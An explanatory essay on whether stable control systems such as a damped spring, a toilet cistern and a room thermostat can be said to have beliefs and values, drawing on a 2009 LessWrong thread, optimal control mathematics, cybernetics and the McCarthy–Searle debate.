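# Can a stable control system have beliefs and values? From a spring and a thermostat to a human being

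## The proposal and the terms it needs

A control system keeps some quantity near a particular level despite disturbances. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, a float valve for the water in a toilet cistern, and the human body for its own temperature and blood sugar. People often describe such systems with words they use for minds, saying for example that the heating thinks it is still winter. Most people would take such a sentence literally if it were about a human being, but hardly anyone would if it were about a cistern. Bacteria, rats and autopilots lie in between, and philosophers and engineers disagree about where literal talk of beliefs and values should begin.

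In 2009 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, made a proposal under Wei Dai's post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). He wanted to take the simplest possible stable control system, find the "beliefs" and "values" that result in its staying stable, and then look for a continuous change of structure leading from that system to a human being. He chose a mass on a spring with a damper, a part that resists motion as a car's shock absorber does. If you pull the mass away from its resting position, it goes back. To find the belief, he asked where an observer could look to learn that the mass is out of place, and he answered that it was the force of the spring. That force also pushes the mass back, so it determines what the system does next, which he took to be its value. He therefore described beliefs and values in the spring as "fully-mixed".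 He ended by asking at what point between the spring and an intelligent agent the distinction starts to form, "if at all".

SilasBarta almost certainly wrote the comment. The writer notes at the end that he posted it separately because it raised different issues, and SilasBarta had another reply to Wei Dai in the same thread. He also used mutual information, the comment's main tool, in other arguments about controllers on the site. The post was up by 9 November 2009, when a later post linked to it.

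Nobody seems to have replied to him directly, but his closing question came up again later in the thread, in a long argument about robot vacuum cleaners. One participant reasoned that having beliefs and values must be a matter of degree, since we can imagine a continuous series of ever better cleaners. This doesn't follow, because a smooth series of machines could still contain an abrupt change, just as water warms continuously but boils at a definite point.

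### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, who wrote often on the site about decision theory, had started from the human end. Human preferences seem to come apart into beliefs and values, and this feels obvious, but he found it much less obvious why it should be so. As a stand-in for the everyday notions he used expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent of this kind has a probability p(w) for each way the world might be, and a utility u(a, w) for how good the result of action a would be in world w. It takes the action with the highest expected utility:

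EU(a) = Σ p(w) · u(a, w), summed over all the worlds w.

The probabilities correspond roughly to beliefs and the utilities to values. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has one number for the chance of rain and others for how much they mind getting wet or carrying the umbrella.

According to Wei Dai, all known derivations of the expected utility formula assume some version of an axiom called Independence, under which what you prefer to happen in one possible world does not depend on what you think happens in the others. He illustrated it with a choice between three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds an apple or an orange depending on a coin he has already tossed. If the coin makes no difference to how much you enjoy the fruit, then under the formula the third box is worth the average of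 the two utilities, minus the penny. An average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers, so an expected utility maximiser never pays. Someone who pays anyway, because they like the idea of an apple in one possible world and an orange in the other, violates Independence by caring about a pattern across worlds.

The utility of a single world can depend on any combination of things in it. Wei Dai made this point in reply to a commenter who thought he had a simpler counterexample, in which a Nintendo is better than a PlayStation if you also get a Nintendo game, and worse if you also get a PlayStation game. The console and the game are in the same world, so that world's utility can depend on whether they match.

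Independence lets an agent value each world separately and then weight those values by probability. Wei Dai thought that human preferences satisfy it at least approximately, but did not know why. One familiar explanation is that a trader could drain money from anyone who violates it by offering a series of swaps that each look attractive. Dai doubted this explanation because the trick needs circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and a person can violate Independence without having any.

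Wei Dai was also puzzled by a point from Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, that the same preferences can be represented by two probability functions, mixed so that neither is recognisably the beliefs. A commenter in the thread dismissed this because the choice of representation doesn't change behaviour. Wei Dai answered that the choice matters a good deal, because people treat beliefs as right or wrong and mostly do not treat values that way. His example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what humanity would want if it knew better. Such an AI would replace people's mistaken beliefs but treat their values with far more respect. If the distinction between beliefs and values is only a choice of notation, the AI has no principled way to decide what to correct.

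Participants in the thread offered some tentative explanations of why the split exists. One is that an agent with separate probabilities and utilities only has to revise the probabilities when new evidence arrives. Another commenter argued that beliefs stripped of values make better building blocks for inference and planning, and that sea slugs and robot vacuum cleaners lack the separation because they would gain too little from it to justify the extra complexity. This at least gives a prediction about SilasBarta's path, which is that the separation should appear where a system uses the same information for many different ends. Wei Dai left open the possibility that the split is an accident of human evolution rather than a general feature of rational minds, though he did not claim this was likely.

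### Feedback and stability

A toilet cistern is a convenient example for the engineering vocabulary, since it has no electronics and most people have looked inside one. An arm connects a float on the water to the inlet valve. When the water level drops, the float drops and the arm opens the valve. As the tank fills, the float rises until the arm shuts the valve.

The tank and its water are the *plant*, the engineers' word for whatever a controller controls. The *controller* consists of the float, the arm and the valve. The *set point* is the water level at which the valve closes, and a plumber can change it by bending the arm. The system uses *feedback*, which means that the level moves the valve and the valve changes the level. A timer that let in nine litres after each flush would fill the tank just as well on most days, but it would do nothing about a slow leak, because the water level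 would have no effect on it.

A system is *stable* around an equilibrium if it returns there after a small disturbance. The cistern's water level comes back if you scoop out a cup, but not if you pour an extra cup in, because the valve can only add water. The cistern is therefore stable only against losses. A pencil balanced on its point is also at an equilibrium, but it isn't stable, because the slightest nudge makes it fall. Stability doesn't show that a system has a controller. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom with no sensor or valve, and SilasBarta's spring may be more like the marble than the cistern.

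### Belief, value and information

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from values by their *direction of fit*. In an example adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both pieces of paper say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective corrects the mistake by changing what he wrote, while the shopper has to change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's record because it is supposed to fit the world and is mistaken when it doesn't. A value is like the shopping list because the world is supposed to be brought into line with it, and a mismatch doesn't make the list mistaken. "Value" here covers desires, goals and preferences as well as weightier commitments.

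On the usual view, a belief leads to action only in combination with a desire. The belief that there is beer in the fridge sends a person to the kitchen only if that person wants a beer. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argued that human minds also contain a more primitive kind of state, "alief", whose representational, emotional and behavioural content is linked by association. An alief sets off behaviour directly, without a desire. If Gendler is right, human beings do not cleanly separate beliefs from values either, and something like SilasBarta's mixture is present at the human end of his path. The resemblance is limited, since a spring has no emotions and forms no associations.

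SilasBarta looked for beliefs by a different route, through *mutual information*. This quantity measures how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once you know Y. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a friend peeks and tells you how it landed. If she always tells the truth, her report removes all your uncertainty, and the mutual information between coin and report is 1 bit. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever way the coin fell, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If she ignores the coin and answers at random, the mutual information is zero. If she always lies, it is 1 bit again, because anyone who knows she always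 lies can reverse what she says.

The liar example shows that mutual information is not enough to account for belief. It measures how closely two things vary together, so it is the same for reports that are always true and reports that are always false. It is also symmetrical. The coin carries as much information about the report as the report does about the coin, yet nobody supposes that the coin has beliefs about the friend. So high mutual information between a spring's force and the position of its mass shows that the force tracks the position, but not that the force is supposed to fit the position, which is what direction of fit requires. SilasBarta's use of the same measure to define a "model" helped start a separate dispute on the site over whether thermostats contain models.

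### What counts as success

Three claims about a control system are easily confused. The weakest is that an observer can attribute beliefs and values to it. A stronger claim is that its beliefs and values are distinct, so that something in its organisation corresponds to each. The third is that the system is conscious. In the vacuum cleaner argument, one participant moved within a few comments from a machine's ability to reach its goal despite interference to the evolution of human consciousness. SilasBarta's proposal concerns only the first two claims, and both can be examined without settling anything about consciousness.

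The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known defence of attributing beliefs and wants to a system, which he called taking the *intentional stance*. An observer who takes this stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Chess players routinely do this when they predict, without reading the code, that a program will rescue its queen. Dennett holds that if this method yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the full sense, and no further hidden fact is needed to make it one.

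We can attribute some belief or value to almost anything, so we need to ask harder questions about each case from the spring to the human being.

An observer may also judge an attributed belief to be false. If the cistern's float is punctured, it sinks, the valve stays open, and water runs down the overflow. The observer may say that the cistern wrongly believes the tank is empty, but only because she has already decided that the float's position stands for the water level. Without that decision, there is only a broken float. Commenters in the thread discussed a robot vacuum cleaner that carries on as if it were cleaning a floor when its wheels are off the ground. One took this to show that it has no real values. Another replied that a proofreader who works hard for a client who has given a false name and will never pay is just as ineffective, yet plainly has beliefs and goals. The response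 was that the proofreader could become suspicious, investigate and change his mind, while the vacuum cleaner could not. So a system may be capable of being wrong without being capable of discovering it.

Behaviour alone may not show whether a system's beliefs or its values have changed. If someone bends the cistern's arm so that the water stops two centimetres higher, we could say that the cistern now "wants" more water, or that it wants the old level but "believes" the water is two centimetres lower than it is. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and nothing in the arm favours either. Wei Dai's commenters found the same ambiguity in an imaginary dog that barks less after someone jabs it with a hot poker. One of them, Tim Tyler, held that the dog's values stay fixed: it dislikes pain as much as ever and has learned that barking brings pain. His opponent thought it likelier that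 the jab weakens whatever connections in the brain lead to barking, in which case the dog has acquired neither a new belief nor a new value in particular. The reduced barking fits both accounts. To decide between them, we would need a way to change what the dog wants without changing what it has learned, or the reverse.

The last question is whether attributing beliefs and values to a system adds anything to the mechanical description. Tyler maintained that a utility function can represent any behaviour a computer could produce, including a thermostat's. A critic pointed out that this is trivially true, because any object maximises its utility if we assign 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Tyler replied that splitting a system into utilities and beliefs shows which part of it is fixed and which part responds to the surroundings. That would be worth knowing, but he never produced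 the split for a thermostat, though his critic kept asking. Another commenter explained why the attribution is useful when applied to people and hardly at all when applied to thermostats. People can do an enormous number of things, and knowing what someone wants rules most of them out, whereas a thermostat can do very few things, and we can already predict the next one from its construction. Similarly, anyone who knows that the cistern's valve opens when the float drops gains no further predictions from its supposed wants and beliefs.

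## A damped mass on a spring

SilasBarta's example has three parts. A mass slides along a line, a spring connects it to a wall, and a damper connects it to the same wall. Let x be the distance of the mass from its resting position, v (or x′) its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The motion obeys

m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0,

where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and c the strength of the damper. The spring exerts a force −kx, which points back towards the resting position and grows with distance. The damper exerts a force −cv, which opposes motion in either direction and turns its energy into heat.

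Without the damper (c = 0), the mass reaches its resting position at full speed, overshoots, and swings between the same two extremes forever. Without the spring, the damper slows the mass to a stop, but nothing pulls it back to its resting position. With both, how the mass returns depends on the *damping ratio*, c / (2√(mk)). In units where m and k are both 1, a mass released 10 cm from its resting position with c = 1, a ratio of 0.5, overshoots by about 1.6 cm before settling. With c = 2 or more, it returns without overshooting.

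### The force as a belief

SilasBarta concluded that the spring's force serves as both belief and value, but he left out the damper. The mass's acceleration depends on the total force, −kx − cv. Suppose c and k are both 1 and the mass is at x = 1, moving inwards at speed 1. The spring pulls inwards with a force of 1 and the damper pushes outwards with a force of 1, so the total force is zero even though the mass is away from its rest position. The force that carries information about position is therefore only part of the force that determines the acceleration. This still doesn't separate belief from value in the sense needed here, because nobody can change what the spring's force indicates about x without also changing how hard the spring pulls.

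The amount of information is easy to calculate under some standard assumptions. If the displacement and the measurement noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, a force reading carries

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

about the displacement, where S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the force divided by the variance of the noise. Take a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and a mass that is typically about 1 cm out of place. The force is then typically about 1 newton. A gauge with typical errors of 0.26 newtons gives a ratio of about 15, and ½ log₂ 16 is 2 bits, as much as it takes to pick out one of four equally likely positions. A perfect gauge would give unlimited information, because x can take any value on a continuous scale.

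The noise in this calculation comes from the gauge, though, which can give a wrong reading of the force. The force itself is −kx for every x, and the mass moves the same way with or without a gauge. The spring's force therefore can never misrepresent x, whereas a belief must be capable of misrepresenting the world.

If the spring rusts and loses a tenth of its stiffness, it still exerts exactly the force that a spring of its new stiffness exerts at that distance, and the mass still returns to rest. An observer who still divides the force by the old k will underestimate every displacement, but the mistake is the observer's, not the spring's.

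A better objection is that some beliefs cannot be false either, such as a person's belief that she exists. But she also has many beliefs that can be false, and she can use this one in reasoning with them, whereas the spring has only one state. A kitchen scale also contains a spring, and people call its reading wrong when it shows 480 grams for a 500-gram bag of flour. They can call it wrong because someone made the scale for weighing and printed numbers on its dial. The maker and the cook supply the standard of correctness, and SilasBarta's spring has neither.

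The force passes the mutual information test but fails the test for belief. So "fully-mixed" seems too strong, since it implies that the mixture contains a belief.

### Which costs the spring minimises

Control engineers can infer something like values from a system's behaviour. In ordinary *optimal control*, the engineer chooses a cost function, a formula that scores states and actions, and calculates the control law that minimises the total cost. *Inverse optimal control* starts with a control law and finds the cost functions for which that law is the best possible.

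To apply it here, treat the mass as a plant that drifts freely and the spring and damper as its controller. The plant obeys m x″ = u, where u is the applied force, and the controller supplies u = −kx − cv. Let the cost be the total, over all future time, of

q₁x² + q₂v² + ru².

The weights q₁, q₂ and r set the penalties on displacement, velocity and force. Only their ratios matter, and r must be positive.

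Let V(x, v) be the lowest cost still to come from a given position and velocity, and try the form V = ax² + 2bxv + dv². At every moment the best force minimises the running cost plus the rate at which V changes:

q₁x² + q₂v² + ru² + (2ax + 2bv)v + (2bx + 2dv)u/m.

This is lowest when u = −(bx + dv)/(rm). For that to be the force of the spring and damper, b must be rmk and d must be rmc. At the best force the whole expression must also equal zero, since whatever cost the system incurs now comes off the cost still to come. Putting the values of b and d back in and collecting the terms in x², v² and xv gives a = rkc and

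q₁/r = k²,  q₂/r = c² − 2mk.

With m = k = r = 1, the results for four dampers are as follows.

| Damper c | Damping ratio | Cost that the motion minimises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | x² − v² + u² |
| 1.41 | 0.707 | x² + u² |
| 2 | 1 | x² + 2v² + u² |
| 3 | 1.5 | x² + 7v² + u² |

The third row looks like a sensible set of values. An observer could say that the system dislikes being out of place, dislikes speed twice as much, and dislikes effort. In the first row speed has a negative weight, so the observer would have to say that the system enjoys moving fast. The lightly damped spring is still optimal for that cost function among all controls that bring the mass to rest, but few engineers would choose such a function. Ordinary cost functions, which have no negative weights, require c² to be at least 2mk, or a damping ratio of at least 0.707.

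The control theorist Kalman gave a general test in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if its *return difference* has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. To find the return difference, cut the feedback loop, send in a steady oscillation of size 1 and subtract what comes back round the loop. If the result is larger than 1, the feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at that frequency, and if it is smaller than 1 the feedback makes them worse. For the spring and damper, the square of the return difference at frequency ω is

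1 + [k² + (c² − 2mk)ω²] / (m²ω⁴).

If c² is less than 2mk, the part in square brackets becomes negative at high enough frequencies. When m, c and k all equal 1, it is negative above one radian per second. At about 1.4 radians per second, a shaking force then moves the mass 15 per cent further than it would with no spring or damper attached. Kalman's condition and the formula for q₂ therefore give the same limit, c² = 2mk.

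### Why these values come cheaply

There are several reasons not to read the third row of the table as a discovery about the purpose of a well-damped spring.

The inferred cost function depends on where the observer draws the line between controller and plant. She could equally well treat the mass and spring as the plant and the damper alone as the controller. The same calculation then gives q₁ = 0 and q₂/r = c², so the cost no longer depends on position. With c = 1, the cost rewards speed under the original division but penalises it under the new one, even though the object and its motion are the same.

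The supposed values also change when circumstances change. Suppose the mass of 1 is replaced with a mass of 4, while the spring (k = 1) and the damper (c = 2) stay the same. An optimal controller that still had the cost x² + 2v² + u² would need a stronger damper for the heavier mass, with c about 3.2, but the actual damper is still at 2. If we infer the cost from the new motion, the weight on v² is −4 instead of 2, even though the spring and damper, which were supposed to have the values, have not changed. A person who dislikes being cold puts on more clothes when the weather gets colder, which is much of the reason for describing her behaviour by what she dislikes rather than by how many clothes she wears.

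A third problem is that some cost makes any control law optimal. Take the squared difference between the force actually applied and the force that the law prescribes. For the spring and damper this is

(u + kx + cv)²,

which is zero whenever they do what they always do and positive for any other force. An observer can write down such a cost for every law, including one that flings the mass away, so it is as trivial as the utility function that Tyler's critic said would fit any object.

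The more respectable cost in the table may seem safe from this complaint, but for the spring the two are almost the same thing. For every control that brings the mass to rest,

total cost = V(starting state) + r × the total of (u + kx + cv)² over time.

The first term is the same for all the controls under comparison, so the respectable cost and the empty one rank them identically. For example, if the mass starts at rest at x = 1 and is scored by x² + 2v² + u², the total cost is 2 for the damper with c = 2, about 2.17 for c = 3 and exactly 2.5 for c = 1. The excesses of about 0.17 and 0.5 equal the squared differences, added up over time, between the control each damper applied and the control the c = 2 damper would have applied in the same state.

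Energy offers another candidate for the spring's values. The total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², and the equation of motion gives

dE/dt = v(mx″ + kx) = −cv².

Energy therefore falls whenever the mass is moving and never rises. The mass can stop for an instant at the end of a swing, but the spring immediately sets it moving again. So the energy falls to its minimum at the resting position, which makes it easy to describe low energy as the system's goal.

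A *Lyapunov function* is a function that falls along every path towards an equilibrium. (Energy doesn't quite meet the strict definition, because it stops falling at the instants when the mass is still.) Engineers use these functions to prove that a system is stable. The *converse Lyapunov theorems* show that if a system returns to its equilibrium from every nearby state, then under mild conditions on its equations such a function exists. For the spring, one example is the sum of x² + v² over all the motion that remains from a given state. This total shrinks as the mass moves, because less of the motion remains. Finding a quantity that the system "tries" to reduce therefore tells us only that the system is stable, which we already knew.

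The same system also has many such quantities, and they can rank its states differently. With m = k = 1 and c = 2, both the energy E and the remaining cost V fall as the mass returns. A mass at rest at x = 1.2 is closer to the goal than a mass at x = 1 moving inwards at speed 1 when measured by energy (0.72 against 1), but further from it when measured by remaining cost (2.88 against 2). If these quantities were the spring's preferences, its preferences would contradict each other.

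### Purpose, energy and feedback

So far we have assumed that the spring and damper count as a controller. Many people would deny this, and philosophers and cyberneticians argued about such cases for decades.

The argument goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding paper of cybernetics. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). The paper classifies behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it and *passive* if the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space"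 with something else. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if it is under negative feedback, where the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does. A torpedo that seeks its target is teleological in this sense, but a roulette wheel is not, and neither is a clock, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition.

The spring meets most of these criteria. It has a final condition, and its distance from that condition determines its force. It does not meet the energy criterion, because whoever pulled the mass out supplied all the energy for its return. This is not quite clear-cut, since Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed an active object to store energy from an earlier input, and a stretched spring stores energy. But the energy for the return comes from the disturbance itself, so the spring seems closer to the thrown stone than to the torpedo.

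The energy criterion excludes too much besides the spring. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird only directs energy that stays outside it. In their scheme only active behaviour can be purposeful, so a hawk circling in search of rising air would have no purpose. The criterion would also exclude a toilet cistern, whose float and valve direct water driven by mains pressure. An outside energy source does matter in practice, because it lets a small movement of a float release a large flow. But whether a system has a goal doesn't seem to depend on whether its energy comes from the disturbance, a battery or the mains.

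Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the definitions because they count a perfectly still object as "behaving" if other things move around it, and because they leave "correlation" unexplained. In its ordinary sense, the word means only that two things stand in some relation. This matters for the spring because a mass at rest 30 cm from a wall has a definite spatial relation to the wall, and so does every marble at the bottom of a bowl. Taylor also restated negative feedback more plainly as the effects of an object's behaviour acting indirectly on the object to oppose what it is doing. A mass that stretches its own spring fits this description, unless "indirectly" excludes it.

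In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sensors and controls are driving it. They meant to show that machines can have purposes, but the question also makes it harder to deny that a spring has one. An engineer could replace the spring and damper with a motor that applies the force −kx − cv, using electronic measurements of the mass's position and velocity. The mass would move exactly as before, so if behaviour alone decides whether something is purposeful, the spring is as purposeful as the motor.

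### Trying to exclude the pendulum

The philosopher Ernest Nagel accepted the general cybernetic approach but wanted to exclude cases like the damped spring. On his account, a goal-directed process is *plastic*, meaning that it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent*, meaning that it adjusts when something threatens to stop it from reaching the goal. But a damped spring and a pendulum both meet these conditions, and Nagel saw that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would too.

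Nagel therefore added that the variables governing the process must be independent, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of another. A steam engine's governor meets this requirement. Its spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve, but when the governor is disconnected from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. A pendulum does not meet the requirement, because the law of gravity fixes the restoring force for any given displacement. Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel accepted that this independence is relative to the laws known at the time.

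Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, worked through six versions of the requirement and found counterexamples to each. If the system must have two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes its length. If it must have two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones excludes pendulums, but it also excludes genuine regulators, whose function is to match the restoring forces to the disturbing ones. Nagel's later version allowed for this by exempting any match that the system's own structure brings about, as the governor's does. Bedau answered that the structure of a bowl does the same for a marble, because if the bowl is shattered, the push on the marble is no longer matched by a force returning it. The same reply works for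 SilasBarta's system, because once the spring is unhooked, any length of spring is compatible with any position of the mass.

The last version required a complex and indirect causal connection between disturbance and response. Bedau's counterexample was a pendulum whose string changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Nagel could have given up on a sharp boundary. He had already suggested in 1961, in a passage that Suppes quotes, that whether a system counts as goal-directed may depend on the viewer's perspective. Bedau rejected this kind of answer because it implies that there would be no goals without people to take an interest in them, although undiscovered organisms surely have some. He also argued that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

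His own answer was that the behaviour must benefit something. He imagined an animal that keeps its balance using an organ like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as it would in any other bowl, but it belongs to a goal-directed system because its movements benefit the animal. Many door closers are essentially a spring and a damper, so they would be a real example. A closer fitted to a door benefits the people who want to keep the heat in, but the same closer in a scrapyard may benefit nobody.

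This account explains why the pendulum and the woodpecker seem so different to people, but it has trouble with a smoker reaching for another cigarette, who is pursuing a goal that may benefit nobody, herself included. It also does little to help anyone looking for values in the spring. Bedau held that something can be good only for a thing with interests of its own, and that sticks, stones and specks of dust have none. The value of a door closer is therefore its value to the people in the building, whereas SilasBarta was looking for a value that the mechanism itself has.

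### Resisting disturbances

Engineers usually use a different test for control. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, used the damped spring equation as an example of control in a very broad sense, in which one thing limits the freedom of another. The values of m, c and k limit where the mass can end up. But he argued that if this were enough, every stable object in the universe would be under control and the word would distinguish nothing. In control theory proper, the controlled quantity stays where it is even when conditions change in ways that would be expected to move it. He illustrated this with a ball that stays at one point on the side of a valley while the valley changes shape or gravity grows stronger.

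The spring does badly on this test. If you push the mass with a steady force of 1 newton, and the spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the mass moves 1 cm and stays there until you stop. But many real controllers also fail to cancel a steady disturbance completely. The water in a cistern with a slow leak settles slightly below its usual level, because the valve has to stay partly open to replace the lost water. Joslyn himself accepted that feedback must leave some residual variation. A stiffer spring reduces the displacement, just as a more sensitive valve reduces the drop in water level, so resistance to disturbance seems to be a matter of degree. A very stiff spring would do better on this test than many thermostats.

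The remaining objection is that the spring has no separate sensor. In the cistern, the float responds to the water level and the valve changes it, whereas the spring both responds to the mass's position and changes it. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, argued that the familiar loop, in which a controller receives measurements and sends back commands, is less universal than engineers are taught to believe. He treated control instead as connecting systems so that they constrain each other. Ortega, van der Schaft, Mareels and colleagues (2001), in *Putting Energy Back in Control*, adopted this view and described controller design as adding equations for the variables that the two systems share. A free mass obeys m x″ = u. Attaching a spring and a damper adds u = −kx − cv, so on this account an engineer who chooses k and c for a car's suspension is designing a controller,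 even though it has no separate sensor.

This seems right as a point about control, but the separate sensor still matters because it can fail in a way that the spring cannot. Suppose that the position sensor in the motorised copy of the spring slips by 1 cm. The motor now drives the mass to a point 1 cm from where the engineer wanted it and holds it there, while the sensor reads zero. The reading no longer matches the position, and she can correct the reading without changing the rule that the motor follows. If someone moves the wall end of the real spring by 1 cm, the mass also settles 1 cm away, but this is because the spring has a new resting position, and there is no reading to correct.

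## A room thermostat

An old-fashioned room thermostat senses temperature with a bimetal strip, two thin layers of different metals bonded face to face. Brass expands much more than invar, a nickel steel, so a strip made of the two bends as it warms. If a strip 5 cm long and half a millimetre thick is fixed at one end, the other end moves about 0.07 mm for each degree Celsius. Manufacturers often wind a longer strip into a coil to get more movement. When the room cools, the strip bends until it touches an electrical contact. A small current then flows to a relay, a switch that lets a weak current control a strong one, and the relay turns the heater on. As the room warms, the strip bends away from the contact and the heater goes off. The dial on the front moves the contact, which changes how far the strip has to bend to touch it.

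If the heater went on and off at the same temperature, it would switch constantly whenever the room was near that temperature. Designers therefore leave a gap between the two temperatures, often by adding a small magnet that holds the strip against the contact until the strip pulls hard enough to break away. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might switch the heater on at 19 and off at 21. Between those limits, whether the heater is on depends on which limit the room reached last, and the position of the switch is the device's only memory.

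Unlike SilasBarta's spring, the thermostat has separate parts for sensing and acting. The strip responds to the temperature and the heater changes it, and either can fail while the other still works. The heater's energy comes from gas or the mains, not from whatever cooled the room. The thermostat also has a dial for changing the set point, which the spring lacks.

### McCarthy's three beliefs and one goal

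McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is legitimate to say that even a simple thermostat has beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, admitted that he chose the example partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. His thermostat has a two-degree gap like the one above. He allowed it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

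McCarthy held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair it. He thought that such ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for those whose structure we hardly know. One of his examples was an operating system that won't run a user's program, perhaps because it believes that the user has exhausted his quota or has only just had a turn. An engineer can often test these explanations while knowing very little about how the system works.

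McCarthy decided which beliefs a machine has by judging a whole scheme for assigning beliefs to its states, not each belief separately. In a good scheme, the beliefs come from observation or follow from earlier beliefs, they are mostly consistent, and the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The scheme should also contain no more beliefs than it needs, which is why stones are assigned none. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, even though a car is more complicated than a thermostat.

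He thought that the three beliefs he ascribed to the thermostat did well by these standards. But if a thermostat does what it *believes* will achieve its goal, it also needs a belief about what heating does, and he didn't give it one. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* supplies one by saying that the thermostat "thinks" that closing the switch will make the room warmer. This belief would never change, though. The thermostat closes the switch even when the boiler has run out of oil. The belief might distinguish this thermostat from one wired for cooling, but it doesn't distinguish between the thermostat's own states.

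McCarthy conceded that the ascription brings only a modest benefit, because we understand thermostats well enough without it. The main benefit he claimed was that the same three beliefs apply to all thermostats, however they measure temperature. He also described a fault in his own house, where the upstairs rooms became too hot. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold upstairs, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

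This is a sensible way to look for a fault, because it separates a bad sensor from a bad valve. But a plumber could do the same without the word "believe", by asking whether either thermostat was reading too low.

The legitimacy condition is harder to meet than McCarthy suggests. If a woman thinks the room is too cold, she may shut the window, put on a jumper or complain to the landlord, depending on what else she believes and wants. When we are told that the thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold, we learn that its contact has closed and that the heater will come on unless something is broken. McCarthy could answer that both ascriptions lead us to expect something that tends to warm the room. Even so, the sentence about the woman contains a lot of information that the one about the thermostat does not.

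### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the paper that introduced the Chinese room thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle (1980) also attacked McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. In his view, a science of the mind must be able to distinguish minds from thermostats and livers. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our children do, he argued, then minds are everywhere and the science has failed. He held that real beliefs have a direction of fit, a content and conditions under which they are true, and that they may be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He thought we say a thermostat perceives the temperature only because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

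Searle acknowledged that he was asserting this point without arguing for it. He took it as a starting fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and concluded that any theory that implies otherwise must be false. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a good theory can correct our starting classifications, as happened when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he did not think telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He considered the concept of belief useful only for systems that are best described by ascribing beliefs that meet his conditions, and thermostats are sometimes among them. He imagined telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace.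 The child can understand this without knowing about bimetal strips. McCarthy (1983) noted a similar sentence in the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left in a cold draught will "think" the whole room is cold and will overheat the bed.

Searle could accept both sentences, because he denied that this way of talking is literally true, not that people find it natural. A metaphor can still teach a child how to turn off a furnace.

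McCarthy's reply also makes the definition depend on the observer. If belief depends on how someone can best express what they know, the thermostat might have beliefs for the child but none for a heating engineer. Searle had insisted that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise anyone could count hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental. McCarthy's original paper handles this better by separating usefulness from legitimacy. The engineer may have no use for ascribing beliefs to the thermostat, but that doesn't make it illegitimate to do so.

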